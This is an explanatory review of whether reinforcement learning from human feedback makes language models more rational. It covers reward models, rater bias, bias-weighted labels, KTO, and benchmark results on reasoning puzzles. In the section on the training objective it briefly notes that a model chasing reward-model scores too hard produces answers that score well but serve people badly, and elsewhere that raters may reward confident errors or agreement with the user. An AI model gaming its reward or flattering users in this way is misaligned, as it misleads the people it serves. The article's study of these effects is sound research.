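# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models more rational in decisions?

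## What RLHF does to a model, and what would count as more rational

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers developed the modern form in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games and applied it to language models in 2019. It became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and most well-known assistants have since been trained with some version of it.

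People have claimed that RLHF makes models reason better and decide more rationally. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "rational" means and which two models one compares.

### What each stage takes in and puts out

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network with random initial settings learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as a list of questions would.

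*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, compares how a base model and a tuned model continue the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models correctly name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gives Bush's dates in office and stops.

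Instruction tuning comes next. It trains the base model on requests paired with good answers, which the model learns to predict token by token, much as in pretraining. The resulting model replies to a request instead of extending it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work treats as standard, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. For this stage, they hired about 40 contractors to write answers to roughly 13,000 training prompts.

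Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and converted them into pairs, with a ranking of nine answers yielding 36 pairs. Each pair records which answer the rater preferred, but not why they preferred it or whether it was true.

The reward model is trained on those pairs to score any answer to a prompt. It is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a rater would pick. Ouyang and colleagues found that such models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for higher accuracy.

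The last stage takes the instruction-tuned model, the reward model and a set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels at all. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's settings so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, a model that chases its scores too hard ends up with answers that score well and serve people badly. So trainers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

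average of r(x, y) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the instruction-tuned model at the start, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the two models have moved apart. The number η is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the further training may go in pursuit of reward. (Both Lambert and Ouyang and colleagues write β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/η here.)

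This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use to explain why tuned models behave as they do:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y))

The ideal tuned model scales the starting model's probability for each answer up or down according to the reward. If the starting model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the right answer 2 points higher, the right answer rises to about 45% with η = 1 and about 86% with η = 2. If the wrong answer scores 2 points higher instead, the right answer falls to about 1.5% with η = 1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which answer the raters preferred, though real training only approximates this ideal.

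Several variants are now in wide use. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective but adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In training on AI feedback, a language model makes some or all of the comparisons in place of people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgment of quality with a check and rewards the model when the check succeeds, for instance when the final number matches a known solution or a program passes its tests.

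### What people claim for RLHF

The claim that RLHF makes models more rational can mean different things. It can mean that the tuned model solves reasoning problems that the base model could not solve with any prompt. It can also mean that the tuned model chooses better among bets, offers or treatments, whether or not its reasoning has improved. The most modest version is that the base model already had the ability and RLHF only makes it easier to draw out. Evidence for one version may not bear on the others.

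The modest version, which Lambert calls the elicitation view, has a good deal of support. He compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car, which stays the same while the team spends the season improving everything else. His best example is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two releases, after the institute changed the post-training (everything that comes after pretraining) but left most of the pretraining alone. The formula above is consistent with this view. At η = 1, an answer that the starting model would give once in a million tries needs a reward lead of about 14 points to become as likely as all other answers combined, while an answer the model already gives fairly often needs only a small lead.

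Lambert himself thinks the elicitation view has limits. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a range of reasoning tests, and he expects elicitation to remain the correct description only where post-training is light. But the training in that example is RLVR, so it doesn't support the idea that human comparisons themselves teach a model to reason. Lambert says preference tuning mostly concerns style and brings a smaller gain in capability.

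Strong claims that RLHF makes models more rational are easy to find in print. *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans* (Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues, 2024) opens by crediting RLHF with a pivotal part in improving models' rationality and decision-making. The study then gave ChatGPT and people three kinds of puzzle. ChatGPT got the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule, almost entirely wrong. On the conjunction fallacy (rating "A and B" as likelier than A alone), it scored 28%, against 33.7% for people tested in person and 46% for a group online. On questions where a vivid description conflicts with the base rate, it scored 50%, and the two groups of people scored 56% and 60%. These scores are for a chatbot of early 2024 and shouldn't be taken to describe current models. A more lasting problem is that the study included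 no base model, so we can't tell from its results whether RLHF raised those scores, lowered them or had no effect.

Still, there is a sensible argument behind the claim. Other things equal, raters prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to take truthfulness into account. If correct answers win more comparisons, the reward model learns to score the marks of correctness, and training makes correct answers more frequent. One of the team's results points this way: on tasks where the answer should contain only what the prompt supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. (That comparison also includes the effect of instruction tuning, so RLHF cannot claim all of it.)

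The argument against also starts from the raters, who are fallible and reward what pleases them, which is sometimes a confidently worded error or agreement with what the user already thinks. Ouyang and colleagues mention that their raters had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the user wanted. They also had raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Karanjai and colleagues are confident in RLHF but also worry about fallible raters, since people do poorly on the puzzles in their study. They suggest choosing raters who have shown that they reason well.

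Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the difficulty back to control engineering, which supplied many of reinforcement learning's methods. Success in that field has a clear definition, such as using the least energy to move an arm. Applying reinforcement learning to conversation assumes that people have preferences, that all of them can be expressed as numbers, and that a higher number means better behaviour. Lambert and colleagues point out that a model of human preferences, unlike a control problem, has no known optimum, and that the preferences themselves change over time.

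The last of those assumptions matters most here. A model trained this way becomes more rational to the extent that raters can tell good reasoning from bad in the cases at hand. They can surely do so for a short sum, but there is much less reason to expect that they can for a subtle question about probability where the wrong answer sounds right.

### Beliefs, consistency and goals

"Rational" covers at least three standards. The first is that beliefs should fit the evidence and change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Philosophers call this epistemic rationality, and Bayes' rule is its usual benchmark. The second is that choices should be consistent with one another. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and rewording the options should not change that preference. The third, instrumental rationality, is that choices should serve a given goal.

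A single bet can show the difference between these. An urn holds 30 red balls and 70 blue. A model can choose either $20 for certain or a ticket that pays $100 if the next ball drawn is red, and its instructions are to win as much money as possible on average. The ticket is worth $30 on average, so a model following the instructions would choose it.

A model could put the chance of red at 30% and take the $20 every time, however the offer is worded. Its belief would be right and its choices consistent, since a gambler with a steady dislike of risk would make the same ones, but it would fail to meet the goal in its instructions. A second model could put the chance at 60% and take the ticket. That choice is right, but the belief behind it is wrong, and the model would still take the ticket if the sure amount rose to $40, when it should take the money. A third model could put the chance at 30%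 but take the ticket when the offer mentions 30 winning balls and the $20 when it mentions 70 losing ones. Its belief would be right, but it could not be acting on any stable preference.

So anyone designing a test has to choose which standard to score against, and the choice is sometimes partly arbitrary. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), one of the broader tests, divides economic rationality into 64 elements, from arithmetic and Bayes' rule through transitivity to the equilibria of games. The researchers wrote prompts for 49 of the elements and had a language model generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions from them. The benchmark's correct answers follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, conditions on preferences (transitivity is one) under which a person chooses as if maximising expected utility.

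Those axioms permit caution about money. On questions that need a single right answer, however, the benchmark treats every dollar as worth the same as the last, so the cautious model in the example would lose marks for taking the $20. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted a reference point that was easy to understand. A rising score on such questions can therefore reflect a model becoming less cautious, which is not obviously the same as becoming more rational.

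### Human-like is a different target

All of these standards are normative, meaning they set out how one should decide. A descriptive account sets out how people actually decide, and people depart from the norms in regular ways. They refuse good bets, keep things because they already own them, and punish an unfair partner even when doing so leaves them worse off.

The urn example shows why one model cannot meet both demands. Suppose 65 out of 100 people take the sure $20. A model meant to predict people's choices should give the $20 a probability of 65%, while one meant to win money should give it zero. Raman and colleagues accordingly let users of their benchmark choose whether to grade a model for rationality or for behaving as people do, including their mistakes.

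Shapira and colleagues tested how well models predict human decisions, using 120 pairs of a base model and an aligned model from the same provider. "Aligned" here means only that the model has gone through instruction tuning and, usually, preference tuning. On 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. On simple lotteries, the aligned model predicted better in 62 of 90.

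Both results concern prediction, so the first does not show that aligned models decide worse, nor the second that they decide better. As the paper notes, a model that played every game at its theoretical equilibrium would predict real people badly. Studies that use human scores as a pass mark call for the same caution. Karanjai and colleagues treat ChatGPT's 50% on the base-rate questions as a sign of rationality comparable to people's. The comparison is fair, but people often fail this test, so matching them is a weak sort of rationality.

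### What a fair test holds fixed

Paired checkpoints, two versions of one model saved just before and just after a training step, let researchers isolate what that step did. They keep the base model and its size the same. Size matters in these comparisons. Raman and colleagues tested 14 models of the 2023 generation and found that those with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing on their questions. A difference between a small base model and a large tuned one in such a test may therefore have nothing to do with tuning. For the study's two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the list of models shows a question mark in place of the base model, and nobody outside the company could have assembled paired checkpoints for them.

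Even a clean pair of base and aligned models can differ by several training steps. Shapira and colleagues' aligned models have typically had both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so the gap between base and aligned models reflects the combined effect of the two. Isolating the effect of RLHF requires a comparison that starts from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, and far fewer studies make one.

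Prompt format can also distort comparisons between base and tuned models. Tuned models are trained with a chat template, special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and base models usually are not. Shapira and colleagues controlled for this by running base and aligned models on plain text, and then running both on the aligned model's template. The base models still predicted people better, by about 5 to 1 in either format. Their lead had been nearly 10 to 1 when each model used its own format, so format accounted for part of the lead, though clearly not most of it.

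The method used to read a model's answer can matter even more. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with the beginning of a structured answer and measured the probability that the model gave to "accept" and to "reject" as the next token. When they replaced that ending with looser wording, the total probability that base models gave to valid decisions fell from around 90% to below 10%. An experimenter who had waited for a written reply would have judged the base models hopeless at bargaining, although they lacked only a cue to answer. Room to reason also affects the comparison. Raman and colleagues found that asking a model to explain itself generally raised its score, and tuned models often explain themselves without being asked.

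Luck also matters, because two training runs that differ only in their random seed give slightly different models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) repeated each of their runs with three seeds. They also took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on the instruction data originally used for the other. Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. This is about as close to a controlled experiment as the field gets, and it is a reason to distrust any comparison between tuned models with different bases. However, it covers only instruction tuning, with no human ranking of answers.

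By these requirements, the popular observation that ChatGPT beats GPT-3 is weak evidence that RLHF makes models more rational. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a later base model than the original GPT-3 and instruction-tuned it before any RLHF. ChatGPT also answers in a chat format that the original GPT-3 was not trained to use. Any of these differences could explain a better answer to a question about a bet.

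The effect of RLHF is easier to isolate in InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues compared several versions of GPT-3 with the same architecture. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few worked examples in its prompt. A better prompt alone therefore produced some of the apparent effect of training, much as the elicitation view predicts. Instruction tuning improved on the prompted model, and RLHF improved on instruction tuning. That last improvement was real and due to RLHF, but it was in how much raters liked the answers, which is what RLHF trains for. Using it as evidence of better reasoning would assume the point at issue.

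Since about 2025 it has been harder to attribute a model's behaviour to RLHF, because the assistants people use have also been trained with RLVR. Tülu 3 was still trained in separate stages, with about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts, so one could in principle test the model after each stage. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made RLVR famous in early 2025, mixed the stages. Its developers first ran large-scale RLVR, then used the resulting model to write some 800,000 examples for another round of supervised training, and finished with a stage that combined checkable rewards and preference rewards. No two consecutive checkpoints in that sequence differ only by RLHF.

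The 2026 training recipes that Lambert describes are even more complicated. Several laboratories now train a set of specialist models, each with its own supervised and reinforcement learning, and then teach a single final model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. If a model like that handles the urn problem correctly, the cause could be human comparisons, mathematics problems with checked answers, a specialist's habits or the base model, and we cannot tell which from its final scores. The question is currently easiest to study in fully open releases such as Olmo 3 Think, for which the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints and data from each stage of training. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not released the full details of their training or the intermediate models.

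## How raters' judgments become a reward, errors included

Trainers need a rule for turning raters' choices into reward scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = logistic(β · (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability and equals one half when z is zero. The rater rationality parameter β sets how reliably a rater's choice follows the difference in reward. If answer 1 is better by one point, a rater with β = 0 is guessing and picks it half the time. The rater picks it 55% of the time at β = 0.2, 73% at β = 1, and more than 99% at β = 5. Researchers call a rater who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational". Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the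 recorded choices most probable.

Most trainers leave β at 1, the value that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives for the standard model. They could not estimate a better value from comparisons alone, because doubling β and halving every difference in reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Estimating β also requires some answers whose true rewards are already known.

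A fixed β is still a strong assumption about people. It implies that every rater is equally reliable on every kind of question, and as reliable in the eighth hour of work as in the first. It also implies that mistakes are most common when two answers are nearly equal in quality. For any positive β, the formula predicts that the better answer will win more than half of its comparisons, so it cannot represent a question that most people get wrong.

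### Random mistakes and shared ones

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem, an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People are asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second and so commit the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller and the second option therefore cannot be more probable.

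Suppose a language model writes one correct and one fallacious answer to the Linda problem, and 100 raters compare them. Some raters will make random mistakes, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. In one model the survey describes, raters follow the formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. If 90% of careful raters would prefer the correct answer, the random choices lower its share to 86%, and the learned gap in its favour falls from 2.2 to 1.8. The reward model still favours the correct answer, but by too little, and chance variation in the labels matters less as more are collected.

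Now suppose that 75 of the 100 raters prefer the fallacious answer because they find it more convincing. With β = 1, the reward model fits this split by scoring the fallacious answer ln 3, or about 1.1, higher, because the logistic function equals 0.75 at that gap. With 100 labels, the usual 95% margin of error puts the gap between 0.65 and 1.55. With 10,000 labels split in the same proportion, the range narrows to between 1.05 and 1.14, but the reward model still favours the fallacious answer.

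A majority of this size is plausible for this kind of puzzle. In the study by Karanjai and colleagues, people got about two-thirds of the conjunction questions wrong in person and just over half wrong online. If raters erred at those rates when comparing answers, the learned gap would favour the fallacy by about 0.68 with the first group and 0.16 with the second. Alsagheer, Karanjai and colleagues (2024) report the same scores in *Evaluating Irrationality in Large Language Models and Open Research Questions* and recommend better-educated raters. The online group all had master's degrees, so on these figures using such raters would shrink the error without reversing it. However, judging two written answers may well be easier than solving the puzzle alone, especially if the correct answer includes an explanation. Most questions people ask an assistant are also nothing like the Linda problem.

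The usual check on a reward model would miss an error that raters share. Trainers hold back some comparisons and see how often the reward model predicts the raters' choices. If raters commit the same fallacy in these comparisons as in the training data, a reward model that has learned the fallacy will score better than one that hasn't.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Lowering β for every rater, which treats them all as less reliable, doesn't fix this. It rescales the scores without changing which answer scores higher. In the Linda example, setting β to 0.2 for everyone increases the best-fitting gap to about 5.5, still in favour of the fallacy, because it takes a larger difference in quality to explain why such unreliable raters agreed so often.

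Using different values of β for different labels can overturn the majority. Suppose the 75 fallacious labels have β = 0.2 and the 25 correct ones have β = 0.9. When the two answers' scores are equal, each label pulls on the gap between them in proportion to its β, so the total pull is 75 × 0.2 = 15 towards the fallacious answer and 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 towards the correct one. The best fit then puts the correct answer ahead by about 0.66. To overturn a three-to-one majority, the correct labels need more than three times the β of the fallacious ones.

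Research on robots had already shown that β matters when some evidence is more reliable than the rest. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) considers a robot that can learn what a person wants from demonstrations or comparisons. If the robot assumes that the demonstrations are better than they are, it infers the wrong goal. If it learns a separate β for each type of feedback, it can ask for comparisons instead. The study concludes that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that a noisy rater with a learned β approximates many systematic biases fairly well. This approximation fails when a bias makes most people prefer the worse of two answers, because even a rater with β = 0 would choose the better one half the time.

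Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label, using the rule

β = logistic(k · (θ − D))

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the preference reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of their two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 then gets β = 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05. In practice this comes close to throwing out every label above the threshold.

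D refers to the answer that the rater chose, so a correct answer to the Linda problem keeps full weight. When the team instead made β depend only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, the tuned model did no better than with ordinary RLHF. Because β depends on the chosen answer, it is better read here as the weight given to a piece of evidence than as a description of the rater, which was its original meaning. A rater with β = 0.2 would still lean slightly towards the correct answer, whereas these labels get a low β because they look wrong.

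The experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU's makers wrote its 205 questions on eight biases with help from a psychologist and a medical data expert. The other set, which the paper calls CogBias, has about 29,000 cases on 29 biases after the team removed the questions about stereotyping. For each question, the team paired the correct or least biased option with the most biased one. To simulate raters, they labelled the most biased option as preferred three times as often as the other option.

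ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking judged bias for BRU, and the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct did so for CogBias. The team trained reward models on the weighted labels and used them to tune Mistral-7B, a base model. The table gives the share of test questions each version answered correctly. In the CogBias rows, labels favour the biased option three to one unless stated otherwise.

| Test | Base model | RLHF with β = 1 | RLHF with β set per label |
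|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias | 42.4% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| CogBias, labels split evenly | 42.4% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| CogBias, five biased labels to one | 42.4% | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| BRU, three biased labels to one | about 41% | about 10% | 49.2% |

The column for ordinary RLHF shows that preference training can make a model less rational. When three-quarters of the labels were wrong, the tuned model was wrong about 98% of the time, far more often than its raters, because optimisation magnifies any gap the reward model has learned. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as expected from the arithmetic. When the labels were split evenly, the model had little to learn and stayed near its starting point.

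Setting β per label clearly helped, but the contrast with 1.8% makes 67.6% look more impressive than it is. There were only two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and the base model started below that. The method also raised a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, from 45.8% to 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the tuned Mistral model scored half a point lower than the base model, which was not a significant difference. The gain over the base model on BRU was not significant either, because the test set had only 21 questions.

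How much the method reduced a bias depended on whether the judging model could recognise it. For the 21 CogBias biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method beat ordinary RLHF by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues added noise to the judge's estimates and found that the weights still did more good than harm. They argue from this that the method tolerates a poor judge, but they calculated the effect from the weights alone and did not train new models on the noisier estimates.

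The largest limitation is that no human rated anything. The team chose the proportion of biased labels, and each question had a known correct option. They used some of that knowledge to set up the method, picking k and θ by how well these separated correct from biased preferences on a validation set. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's preferences were backwards and reverse them. A company rating ordinary conversations would often not know which answer was biased. The results also reveal little about reasoning, since the models answered with just A or B.

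A language model that is allowed to discount people's stated preferences could discount reasonable ones along with fallacies. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown them to be less rational. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the correct answer follows from the rules of probability. It would be weaker for a rater who prefers a cautious investment plan, because a judge could easily mistake that preference for a bias.

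### Do more rational raters give better labels?

Another approach is to choose the raters more carefully. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten people a 20-item test of rationality and sorted them by score. The participants then judged, in two rounds, whether GPT-4's answers to 25 other rationality questions were correct. The high scorers gave the same verdict both times in 92% of cases, and the low scorers in 45%. The high scorers disagreed with an expert's labels 8% of the time, and the low scorers 34%.

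This is real human data, but there is very little of it. The 45% is also odd, because it makes the low scorers about as consistent as someone flipping a coin in both rounds, who would repeat a yes-or-no verdict half the time. But coin flips would also disagree with the expert half the time, and the low scorers disagreed only a third of the time. The expert was a single doctoral student in psychology. At one point the paper describes the better group as legal experts and the other as the general population, so the groups may have differed in more than their test scores.

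Even a large study of this kind would need to measure consistency separately from accuracy. A rater who always falls for the conjunction fallacy is perfectly consistent, but repeatedly passes the same error to the reward model. Of the two measures, only agreement with the expert could reveal this. It is also not very surprising that people who do well on one set of rationality questions do well at marking another. This does not show that they would be better judges of medical advice or essays, and Alsagheer and colleagues did not train a reward model on anyone's labels. Their proposals to screen raters in advance, audit their consistency and weight their labels by reliability are sensible but untested.

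A good rater may also judge differently on a bad day. Lambert and colleagues pointed out that people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the training treats each label as independent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) extend this idea to raters under sustained stress. They hypothesise that distressed raters come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and are slow to suggest practical help.

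They show with arithmetic how this could survive averaging. If a fifth of all labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The learned reward gap then moves from zero to about 0.12. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, even if the raters are independent.

Shared working conditions can make raters' judgments correlated, which doesn't change the average shift but makes it much harder to measure precisely. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the judgments within each group are modestly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical), they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

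All these figures are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state clearly that they collected no data from raters. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers look at violent and abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. In the rest of the paper, they propose five predictions, text measures for emotional style, and a pilot study. Testing their most direct prediction, that a preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records that only the companies hold.

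The pilot would use 200 prompts to compare three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, taken after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. It could show whether emotional style changes after preference tuning, but not whether raters' stress caused the change. Any link to raters' stress would be especially remote for this model, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in its preference tuning.

### KTO and the borrowed shape of human value

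The methods so far treat human bias as something wrong with the labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, instead build a theory of human bias into the training formula. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It borrows from prospect theory, the two psychologists' account of how people choose between gambles, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀, the value a person feels is

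v = (z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and v = −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

The exponent makes each further dollar matter a little less. The multiplier of 2.25, the median among the people tested, represents loss aversion. On this scale, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 has a value of about −130. Ignoring how people distort probabilities, someone with these values would reject a coin flip that risked $100 unless they could win more than $250.

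KTO needs no pairs of answers, only a label saying whether each answer is desirable or undesirable. It measures how much more likely the model in training is to give an answer than the starting model was, as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. This number takes the place of dollars. The reference point is the average drift between the two models, so a desirable answer counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than that. A logistic curve then converts the gain or loss into value, with separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers. (The paper uses β for the steepness of this curve, which is unrelated to the reliability of a rater.)

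Because the logistic curve is flat at both ends, an answer far from the reference point has little effect on training. Suppose a rater mistakenly marks as desirable an answer that the model has already learned to avoid strongly. At five units below the reference point on the curve's scale, the slope is under 3% of its value at the reference point, so the label changes the model very little. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as protection against noisy feedback, but warn that the model may also learn little from answers that are important but hard to learn.

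There is no such protection against mistakes that raters share. The paper proves that when raters contradict one another, DPO can favour the answer that a minority preferred if the starting model leaned heavily towards it. With raters split 60 to 40 and a drift penalty of 0.1, the starting model would have to give the minority's answer about 58 times as often as the majority's for this to happen. KTO in its default form always shifts the odds towards the majority's answer. That is an advantage when the majority is right, but in the Linda example it would move the model towards the fallacy.

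KTO did better than DPO in its developers' tests, which used the same instruction-tuned model and the same data for both methods. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 39.0% before preference tuning, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. On a collection of harder reasoning tasks, it scored 46.3%, 44.1% and 52.6%. Replacing KTO's curve with a straight line cut its score on the harder tasks to 6.1%. Others have since built on the method, including *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts it to make reasoning models more factual.

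Training a model with a formula from prospect theory does not necessarily make the model loss-averse. The value function describes how a person is assumed to feel about the model's answers, and its gains and losses are changes in the probability of a piece of text. If raters mark answers as desirable when they accept every bet with a positive average return, KTO trains the model to accept those bets.

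The standard version of KTO gives desirable and undesirable answers the same weight, so it isn't loss-averse about text. After correcting for how many there were of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results by weighting desirable answers the same as undesirable ones or up to one and a half times as heavily, which is if anything the reverse of the loss aversion Kahneman and Tversky found in people. They also say that a curve fitted to money gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. They prove that DPO and a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF already imply value functions of the same general family, so KTO differs from them less than its name suggests. Their benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, but not how the tuned models choose between gambles.

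## Evidence that tuned models move towards textbook-rational answers

The case that tuning makes models more rational began with tests using questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 onwards, on such questions, and added ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023.

Of the 200 puzzles, 150 followed the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought. In one of them, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting price for the camera is 40 cents, but then the potato alone would cost $1.40. The correct prices are 20 cents for the camera and $1.20 for the potato. Others involve people or machines working side by side, or something that doubles every day. The remaining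 50 puzzles were semantic illusions, questions that contain a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?"

The team wrote new versions of the puzzles because the famous originals were probably in the models' training data. They marked each answer as correct, intuitive (the tempting error) or atypical (any other error). For comparison, they gave 500 people four puzzles each and excluded the 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help.

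The smallest models mostly failed to understand the puzzles. GPT-1, for example, answered one with "a lot". Larger models understood the questions better but gave the tempting wrong answer more often. On the cognitive reflection puzzles, this error made up less than 5% of answers from the early models, 21% from a mid-sized GPT-3 and between 70% and 90% from the largest GPT-3 models. People made it 55% of the time. The error became uncommon with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 did not make it at all.

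| Who answered the cognitive reflection puzzles | Correct | Tempting error | Wrote out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | one person |
| text-davinci-003, a late GPT-3 model | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 100% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-4, told to give the shortest answer | 88% | 10% | 0% |

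ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually worked through a puzzle in writing before they answered. When told to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation, ChatGPT's share of correct answers did not change significantly, while GPT-4's fell by 7 points. Written reasoning therefore explains only a small part of GPT-4's success. It helped text-davinci-003 more, although that model most often reached a different wrong answer once it started using algebra.

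The semantic illusions, which require no arithmetic, showed a similar pattern. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) reported in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, an earlier account of the research, that text-davinci-003 fell for 72% of them, ChatGPT for 16% and GPT-4 for 8%. When tested separately on the facts it needed, text-davinci-003 got all of them right. For example, it correctly answered that whales have no gills, but still answered the question about where the gills are.

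OpenAI had trained both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT with RLHF, yet text-davinci-003 still made the tempting error 80% of the time. The use of RLHF therefore cannot by itself explain the large improvement from one model to the other. Hagendorff and Fabi thought it likely that OpenAI had fine-tuned the newer models on step-by-step reasoning, but OpenAI had published too little for them to check. A better round of RLHF could also have contributed, for example if raters preferred answers that showed their working.

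The older model already had some of the ability. With 45 solved examples in its prompt, text-davinci-003 got 77.5% of all 200 puzzles right, almost the same as ChatGPT's 79.5% without examples. The examples could have given away the trick to some puzzles, such as that something that doubles daily is half its final size one day before the end. But they also improved the answers to the semantic illusions, which have no such trick in common. This fits the elicitation view that tuning mostly draws out what a model can already do.

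The Cognitive Reflection Test has since become too easy to distinguish between good models. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that six models from 2024 and early 2025 all scored 100% on it, compared with 21% for people. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored only 33% on an abstract version of the Wason card task, although both scored 100% when the cards were about drinking ages.

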